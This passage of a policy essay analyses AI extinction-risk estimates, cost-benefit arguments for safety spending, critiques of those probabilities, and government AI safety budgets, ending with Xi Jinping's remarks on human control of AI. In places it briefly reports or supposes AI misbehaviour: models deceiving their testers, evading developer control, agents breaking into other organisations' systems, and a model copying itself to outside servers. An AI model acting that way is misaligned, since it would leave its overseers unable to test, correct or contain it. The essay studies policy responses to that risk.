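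Governments also need to be able to act on the information. If AISI found that a model could evade its developer's control, it could tell the developer and advise ministers, but it could not keep the model off the market. A legislature can fix this without knowing the probability of extinction, by deciding in advance what happens if a model fails a test. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act works roughly this way, since it has no effect until the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Reuters reports that a draft bill Anthropic pitched to lawmakers that autumn would let a federal judge suspend a model on similar grounds.

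But no judge would call a 5 percent risk over a century "imminent", so officials could fully accept the median AI researcher's estimate and still be unable to use the power. They would have to wait for evidence about a particular model, and tests might not produce any if the model was good at deceiving its testers.

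## What a few percent would justify in public spending

A government can use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to pay for safety research, even without proof that a particular model is dangerous. Governments already use this method for crash barriers and air pollution. It puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death and compares that with the cost of achieving them. Applied to extinction, it produces enormous figures, and economists and computer scientists disagree about whether these figures are meaningful.

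### The price of a small reduction in risk

Cost-benefit analysis relies on expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. To compare lives with dollars, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official value of a statistical life, for a base year of 2025.

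The United States had about 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026). A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that they all die would save about 342,000 lives in expectation, worth $4.85 trillion at the official value per life. A $100 million programme would break even if it cut that chance by about 2 in 100 million.

This calculation depends on how much the programme reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Even at a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, 50,000 times lower than the 5 percent survey median, the programme should be paid for if it removes more than about 2 percent of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent but thinks nothing can lower it should pay nothing.

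The official price works only for small changes in risk. At that price, completely removing a 5 percent risk would be worth $710,000 to each American, far more than most could pay. The price also covers only deaths. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and no agency has set a price for disempowerment.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because what people will pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to the risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, acknowledges this. It still multiplies a fixed $5 million by the number of people in the world, because cost-benefit analysis is partly meant to protect decisions from such irrationality. The rule is a sensible way to treat risks consistently, but the trillions it produces no longer measure what people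 would actually pay.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the official method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They wrote the chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), but their argument doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. They define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people.

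Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is constant. An American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

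Shulman and Thornley propose a package that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccine prototypes, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume the package lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest rate they found in official guidance, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

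The package passes a cost-benefit test even on these cautious figures. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The case for the spending depends on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, for which there are no data. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. The thought experiment restates the assumption without supporting it, although the bar does sound low, since the package would need to remove only about 5 percent of the total risk. On the cautious figures, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if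 it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise. On its own, that $10 billion would break even if it cut the decade's risk by about 1.5 in 100,000, a much smaller reduction than the whole package needs. That is about one seven-hundredth of the decade's AI risk if Ord's estimate is spread evenly over the century.

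The pandemic spending has better evidence behind it, though. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century. If the measures cut the annual risk of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. A finance ministry could accept this argument without believing any forecast of extinction. AI has no comparable record of past disasters, so the case for AI spending depends much more on estimates like Ord's.

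Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their main calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* shows how much they would dominate it. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and a new 10 billion replace them every century for a billion years, destroying the Earth would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, ten million times the present population. A government that counted all of them equally would have to impose extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would vote it out. They would let citizens decide how much to pay for things that mainly help the far future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. At $5 a year per American, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

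### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), looks at AI alone and starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up almost 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

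In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't after about ten years. The risk that remains after spending *x* is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−α*x*)]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The table shows the best amount to spend each year according to the model, ignoring future generations unless stated.

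| Assumption | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The second row is close to the AI Impacts median, since 5 percent spread evenly over a century is about 0.5 percent a decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

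These results look too high by Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, which is more than removing all of that risk would be worth, and it removes only two-thirds of it.

The likely cause is that the equations measure the value of a life in years of income but seem to count ten years of spending as one. In the baseline case, counting the full cost means that even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

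An estimate of zero would also be a poor guide to policy, because it depends on a guess about effectiveness. Jones also gives a simpler estimate, in which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. He multiplies 0.01 by the 1 percent risk and by 180, the value of a life in years of consumption, and gets 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 0.2 percent of GDP a year, or tens of billions of dollars annually.

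The two answers differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the first few billion dollars achieve. In the simpler estimate, early spending buys far more safety per dollar than later spending, while in the full model the first billion buys hardly more than the hundredth. The simpler estimate's assumption seems more realistic for a young research field, where early money can go to the most promising ideas, but neither Jones nor anyone else cited here has measured how the returns change as spending grows.

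Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending would reduce the risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of one year's GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower their 1.85 percent risk by about 0.008 percentage points, one-twelfth of the reduction they assume. Covid-19 is a weak guide to how well such spending would work, because governments knew that keeping people apart would slow the virus, and no measure against loss of control over AI is as well understood.

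### The case against using the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, but extinction from AI has no such group of comparable cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

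A forecaster can also calculate a probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction, and that ordinary scoring would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. Showing reliably that the other is more accurate would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

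In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' estimates, which would include the AI Impacts survey.

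They say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Their objection is about legitimacy. A democratic government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and "some experts feel it is 10 percent" is a weak explanation to give a company that can no longer publish its model.

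The researcher Ben Garfinkel adds a reason to suspect the numbers are too high. He points out that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. A person who first hears of a poorly understood danger might reasonably start with an estimate of around 10 percent, so an estimate of that size may reflect ignorance about AI more than evidence of danger.

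The legitimacy argument is strong against a ban but much weaker against a research budget, because a $100 million programme costs each American about 30 cents and forbids nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Much safety testing would qualify, because it also finds ordinary security flaws.

Their complaint does expose a weakness in the break-even calculation. Nobody can tell whether a programme cuts the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million or by nothing, so supporters of almost any proposal could claim that it passes. A programme could also increase the risk by the same amount, for example if its research helped companies build more capable models sooner. With a threshold this low, officials cannot use the calculation to tell good programmes from useless ones and would have to choose on other grounds.

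### What would a programme change?

A finance ministry could not work out what its spending would achieve from p(doom) alone, even if the estimate were reliable. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how an intervention changes the outcome. In the reader's example, if astronomers were certain that they could deflect any asteroid, the probability of extinction from one would be close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake, because the useful number is the risk if nobody acts.

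For AI, that number is hard to define. The commenter noted that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but a future in which AI companies don't try to make their systems safe is unrealistic. A ministry can still compare two realistic futures, one with the programme and one without it, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy. Stuart Russell implied the same comparison at Schumer's forum when he complained that doom is a decision problem. But the AI Impacts survey did not include a question about it, and Shulman and Thornley had to assume the answer.

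### Declining to act also assumes a probability

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, noting that they make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and what the range is. Calling a risk negligible is also an estimate, and a less precise one than 0.1 percent.

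A government that rejects a $100 million programme because the risk of AI-caused extinction is too small is acting as if the programme would cut that risk by less than 2 in 100 million. It may never have written that number down, and it may be right, but it has no better evidence for it than Hinton has for his 10 percent. This argument applies unless the government gives another reason for rejecting the programme, such as a better use for the money.

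Hickman's main example is less convincing. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and some news outlets predicted that it would not happen, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 to 70 percent. This shows that numbers are clearer than words and can be updated as new evidence arrives. But human extinction, unlike invasion, has no precedent, and forecasts of it cannot be checked so quickly. Her better point is that policymakers can learn from forecasters which events would make them more worried, and watch for those.

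Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk should count in both directions. If governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, they should presumably also check that those policies are enough when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in a note that they looked only for reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a fair rule for restrictions, but it gives no reason to think the estimates are too high rather than too low.

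In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) says that people who dismiss the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or think that society should ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both positions unreasonable. He thinks AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1 percent chance that AI will become, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving.

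A critic commenting on Chappell's post argued that safety research would be a poor investment even if the risk were 1 percent, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist and most current work has no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell answered the critic's doubts about superintelligence but said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment on this objection. It matters more for a budget than the doubts about superintelligence, because it concerns what the money would achieve. The critic also thought that existing AI posed no extinction risk and that researchers therefore had nothing relevant to study, but six months later they had at least one real case in the Hugging Face hack.

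## Public money for AI safety compared with stated concern

Nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction, but several governments have paid for it. Their spending is stronger evidence of concern than speeches, because money spent on AI safety cannot be spent on anything else. Budgets are still easy to misread, since a minister announces a sum, a legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it), and an agency may then spend only part of it. The National Audit Office (2025), which checks the British government's accounts, found that in 2024–25 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £735.5 million less than it had estimated. DSIT housed AISI, Britain's institute for testing AI models, and the underspend was about twelve times AISI's current annual funding.

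### Britain's £100 million and £400 million

In his October 2023 speech, Sunak said Britain had "already invested £100m in a new taskforce", and that this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The taskforce was six months old and cannot have spent close to that much. A week later, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the £100 million an "initial" investment and referred to the taskforce's funding for 2024–25, which was still to come.

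The £100 million also covered work other than safety. The same paper lists finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities as core parts of the taskforce's mission. Those jobs stayed in DSIT when the taskforce became AISI. The paper doesn't break down the money by purpose, so £100 million, the best-known figure for British spending on AI safety, is an upper limit.

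A UK Parliament web page about the Lords report on language models gives a much larger figure, £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade. That figure probably comes from a promise in DSIT's paper to repeat the 2024–25 funding every year until then, as long as AISI could show it still needed the money. The paper gives no total.

The later record is consistent with £400 million but does not confirm it. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the Treasury gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2026) repeated the figure in its July annual report and said it covers the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. That leaves £160 million of the £400 million for the period before April 2026. The total would reach £400 million if the first £100 million lasted two years and AISI got £60 million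 in the third, but this split is inferred rather than taken from payment records.

The annual report's spending chart includes the Information Commissioner's Office, at £11 million, but not AISI, whose spending is probably several times larger. The commissioner runs a separate public body, while AISI was a directorate inside the department, so its costs are included under broader headings. Computer Weekly reports that AISI is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its spending will soon be even harder to track, since it should then appear in different accounts.

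In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years the money covers. If it covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI's average budget rises from £60 million to £90 million a year.

### Ten million dollars, three years running

The US AI Safety Institute began with $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year budget. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, four senators praised this as "initial funding". Three of them, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, had hosted the forum on doomsday scenarios with Chuck Schumer a few months earlier.

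According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the institute, by then renamed CAISI, received its initial $10 million again in both 2025 and 2026. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had requested an extra $47.7 million for AI, and a coalition letter published by the campaign group Public Knowledge (2025) urged Congress to grant it. CAISI's funding is about half a percent of NIST's 2026 budget, which a later letter from another campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), puts at $1.85 billion.

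CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Including this money, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at $15 million. The Trump administration requested $27 million for 2027. Congress had not yet appropriated that money as of 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the draft spending bill was still awaiting committee consideration (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

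The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, about the price of one F-35 fighter. Its claim that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match the share of public spending that Britain gives AISI looks too high. AISI gets £60 million a year out of roughly £1.3 trillion in British public spending. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, would be around $320 million, still more than twenty times what CAISI gets.

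### Canada, the EU and Japan

In its 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. The European Commission reportedly set aside about €46.5 million to start its AI Office, but this is not purely a safety budget, because the office promotes European AI as well as enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Japan opened its institute in 2024 inside a public agency that does a lot of other information technology work. The institute's cost is difficult to isolate because several ministries contribute to its work.

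The table also includes two smaller British items. The Alignment Project is a research fund that AISI runs with partners, and the minister Kanishka Narayan described it in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports the other item, the National Agentic Security Unit, a new body in the 2026 Budget.

| Period | Recipient | Sum | Status | Source |
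|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | UK taskforce, then AISI | £100m | Announced | Sunak |
| To end of decade | AISI | £400m | Announced, with conditions | UK Parliament |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | AISI | £240m | Allocated | DSIT |
| Not stated | AISI, additional | £120m | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| From 2025 | Alignment Project | Up to £27m, from several funders | Announced | Narayan |
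| Not stated | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Announced October 2026 | Professional Security |
| Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | US AISI, then CAISI | $10m a year | Appropriated | FedScoop |
| Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | US AISI, then CAISI | $10m in total | Loan | Institute for Progress |
| Fiscal year 2027 | CAISI | $27m | Requested | Institute for Progress |
| Five years from 2024 | Canadian institute | C$50m | Announced | 2024 federal budget |
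| From 2024 | EU AI Office | About €46.5m | Announced | Press reports |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The £400 million presumably includes most of the £240 million, for example. Every figure is for money that a government planned or permitted, rather than a final record of what an institute spent.

### How much of it is for loss of control?

Much of this money pays for work that has little to do with extinction. DSIT's 2023 paper lists four areas that AISI would test: misuse by criminals and terrorists, harms to society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The paper gives no budget for any of them. If AISI had divided £60 million a year equally among them, loss of control would have received £15 million, but there is no evidence that it did, and bias has since lost priority.

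AISI's grants are easier to separate. Its Systemic Safety Grants, meant to make society more resilient to AI, were worth £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that a further £5 million went into a Challenge Fund for problems such as misuse and the protection of critical systems. The Alignment Project is the one aimed at keeping AI systems working towards the goals people give them. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by March 2026 it had grown to as much as £27 million, twice the other two programmes combined.

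That makes loss of control the largest subject among these three grant programmes, which suggests the government did not consider it science fiction. In the same written answer, Narayan said that many experts take possible loss of control seriously, and presented the project as part of AISI's response. The grants therefore count as acting on the estimate, although Canadian public bodies and others pay part of the £27 million.

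The October 2026 package is easier to divide because the Treasury listed most of its purposes separately. It allocated £165 million for biological threats, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for a "cyber shield". The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which appeared in the Budget a few days later, will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI agents do things they should not. It is the clearest example of public money for dealing with AI that escapes its operators' control.

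But the unit is a response to incidents more than to forecasts. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, links the package to cyber risks and to the recent incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government would have had reasons to fund most of the package even without estimates of extinction risk.

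American documents make it harder to separate spending on loss of control from other AI spending. Of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI in 2026, $45 million went to research and measurement outside CAISI. The extra $16 million the administration requested for CAISI in 2027 would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Some of those tests might look for signs that a model is escaping control, but the Institute for Progress's summary of the request lists no separate amount for this. The federal technology fund's loan was for studying "dual-use capabilities", which usually means abilities that could help someone build a weapon.

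### Safety money and promotion money

In his speech, Sunak mentioned £100 million for the safety taskforce and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, about ten times as much, though he did not compare the two himself. He also announced another £100 million for using AI to find treatments for incurable diseases, the same amount he had given the taskforce.

These sums cover different periods, so the Spending Review allows a fairer comparison. The Treasury set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and AISI's £240 million came out of it. Highways Magazine, a trade publication, gives the period as 2026–27 to 2029–30, the same four years as AISI's settlement. The ratio then takes two steps:

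- £2,000 million − £240 million = £1,760 million for everything else in the plan
- £1,760 million ÷ £240 million ≈ 7.3

The government gave AISI £60 million a year and set aside £440 million a year to expand and spread the use of AI, or £7.30 for every pound that went to AISI. The spending on AI expansion includes a twentyfold increase in Britain's public computing capacity for AI, up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, and new university courses.

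The ratio of safety spending to promotion spending depends on what counts as promotion. According to the UK government, the state's main research funder committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. If none of that overlaps with the action plan, the ratio widens to 1 to 14. A later £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which a minister described to the Lords in June 2026, could also count as promotion. But DSIT promised AISI priority access to the public supercomputers, so part of the promotion money also pays for safety tests.

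| Government | Safety | Promotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | £100m for the taskforce | Almost £1bn for a supercomputer | About 1 to 10 |
| UK, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m for AISI | £1.76bn for the rest of the action plan | 1 to 7 |
| Canada, 2024 | C$50m for its institute | About C$2.35bn for the rest of the AI package | 1 to 47 |
| US, 2026 | $15m for CAISI | More than $5bn for AI in science | More than 1 to 330 |

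The American figure for promoting AI is the more than $5 billion that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, announced on 22 July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). When Jay Obernolte asked him about CAISI's budget at a House committee hearing that day, Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The ratio of 1 to 330 exaggerates the difference, because the $5 billion comes from more than 15 agencies and probably covers several years. If it were spread evenly over five years, the annual amount would still be about 67 times CAISI's working budget.

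The European figures are too different to compare in this way. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for giant AI computing centres. Much of that money was supposed to come from companies and member states, while the AI Office's initial funding came from the EU's own budget.

A ratio of 1 to 7 or even 1 to 47 is weak evidence of how dangerous a government thinks AI is, because supercomputers cost much more than researchers. Governments also spend far more on building roads than on studying how to prevent crashes, which doesn't show that they think crashes are unlikely. The ratios are more useful for following one government over time. Britain's moved from about 1 to 10 under Sunak, who quoted the extinction statement, to 1 to 7 under a Labour government that said much less about extinction.

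### Do small budgets show disbelief?

Some people infer from these budgets that, whatever ministers say in speeches, they must think the chance of AI killing everyone is close to zero. The reasoning is roughly that if ministers really put the chance at 5 percent, they would spend far more than £60 million a year on preventing it.

By the break-even method, raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million for a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.4 in 100 million. An official who believed the survey median and thought testing had any real effect could easily justify the increase.

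But the conclusion does not follow, because that official has to believe both that the risk is real and that money would reduce it. Asteroids show how much the second belief matters. NASA spends well over $100 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids and learning how to deflect them, many times CAISI's budget. RAND estimated that an asteroid about 3 kilometres across strikes once in 10 million years. Smaller impacts are more common, but hardly anyone would infer from these budgets that Congress thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to end civilisation. A better explanation is that telescopes find asteroids, so Congress knows what the money will achieve.

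Stated concern has also been a poor predictor of spending in the United States. CAISI's first $10 million became law under Biden, whose spokesman had said that the administration was taking the extinction warning "extremely seriously". The third $10 million became law under Trump, who later said that he had no concerns about extinction. Trump's administration then asked for almost three times as much. Congress decides the final amounts, so they only partly reflect what either president wanted.

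Governments do not appear to have used the estimates to set their budgets. None of the budget documents described here derives a sum from a probability, whether 5 percent or one in a million. Officials seem to have renewed the previous year's amount and added to it when something went wrong, rather than doing the calculation and rejecting the estimates because they found the risk negligible.

### Hiring, regulation, companies and a new institute

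Governments have several possible defences against the charge that they spent too little, and the figures support some of them better than others.

One possible reason governments did not spend more is that they could not find enough qualified people. This was clearly true in Britain at first. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and over 100 technical staff by 2026. Another £500 million in 2023 would mostly have gone unspent or to consultants.

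Money does not seem to have been AISI's main constraint since then either. Its £60 million a year comes to a little under £600,000 for each technical employee. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a technical employee at CAISI, including overheads, at about $350,000 (roughly £260,000). AISI also has to pay for support staff, computing and grants, but it could apparently have afforded to hire more people.

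The same defence is weak for the United States. At $350,000 each, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computers. Kratsios told Obernolte's committee that experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that recruiting them "does require resources". A shortage of experts is a reason to pay more for each one. CAISI was also able to attract good people. Its new director in April 2026, Collin Burns, was a former Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job.

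Governments could also point out that a law requiring companies to test their models costs the government very little and may reduce the risk more than a large research budget. This is a good defence for California, and for the EU, whose AI Office can fine a company far more than the office's own start-up budget. It doesn't help Britain or the US federal government, which had passed no such law. They had relied mainly on research and voluntary testing, so the size of their research budgets matters more.

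Companies pay for much of the testing themselves, which public budgets don't include. Under the October package, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they are for work on biological threats, not loss of control. They also recreate a problem that Sunak wanted AISI to solve, since a laboratory that depends on free access to a company's models may hesitate to criticise them. The package suggests that companies can help pay for safety work, but it doesn't show that government can leave the work to them.

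Finally, AISI was new, and new organisations start small. This is a good explanation for its budget in 2023 but a poor one for its budget in 2026. The £240 million settlement averaged £60 million a year until 2030, a period in which AI Impacts' respondents, the companies and the government's own scientists all expected models to become much more capable. If the extra £120 million covers the same years, it raises the total by half, which suggests that by October 2026 ministers no longer thought the original amount was enough. Age explains even less of CAISI's funding, which stayed at $10 million for three years.

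Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill to give it a permanent legal basis provides only $20 million. He proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right number. At the hearing in July, he cited the "loss of control at OpenAI", which had led to the Hugging Face hack, as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the larger sum. If Congress appropriates the $100 million for the reason Obernolte gave, it will be the first substantial US spending tied to losing control of AI.

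More money might not improve safety much, however, if the government ignores CAISI's findings. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on the decision to take Anthropic's models offline, although it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. That June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Commercial or security concerns may explain this, but a lack of money cannot, because publishing a finished assessment costs almost nothing.

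## Chinese officials and experts

Xi Jinping, China's president, brought up human control of AI with Donald Trump at two meetings in a row, although American officials who argued against slowing down AI usually pointed to China. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said the world's two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). He raised it again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

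Chinese officials, advisers close to the state and independent scientists often use the same words about AI, but a professor who signs an open letter does not speak for the government as Xi does. Advisers' statements are harder to interpret, because advisers may be passing on official thinking or trying to change it.

### What Xi said in Shenzhen

In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, one sentence of Xi's remarks is about AI. Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against "AI safety risks" (人工智能安全风险) and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

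The first phrase is vague because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. The English version in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), credited to the state news agency Xinhua, uses "security risks", which could cover a stolen model, a hacked power grid or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The second phrase is much closer to the danger the extinction estimates are about, although Xi avoided the blunter term 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control").

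Xi gave no probability. Taken literally, "always" rules out any chance of losing control. That standard is stricter than the one for aircraft, and no developer could prove that a model meets it. Xi was presumably stating an aim, and his wording, like Sunak's "unlikely", does not show how large he thinks the danger is.

He certainly did not treat the risk as zero, since he raised the subject himself. It is less clear how much it mattered to him, because the official account mentions AI at the end of a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. The remarks are also not evidence of how Beijing reacted to the 5 percent median when it was new, because they came later, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

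US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the same meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi may still have agreed, because he had accepted a narrower commitment in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

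The two accounts address different dangers. Bessent's version would not stop a model in a company's laboratory from copying itself to outside servers, even if a general personally approved every air strike. Xi's version would cover that case, but he did not say how anyone would carry it out.

Bessent's version is not very concrete either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a person must do, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by a machine takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

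Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

### A dialogue with two names

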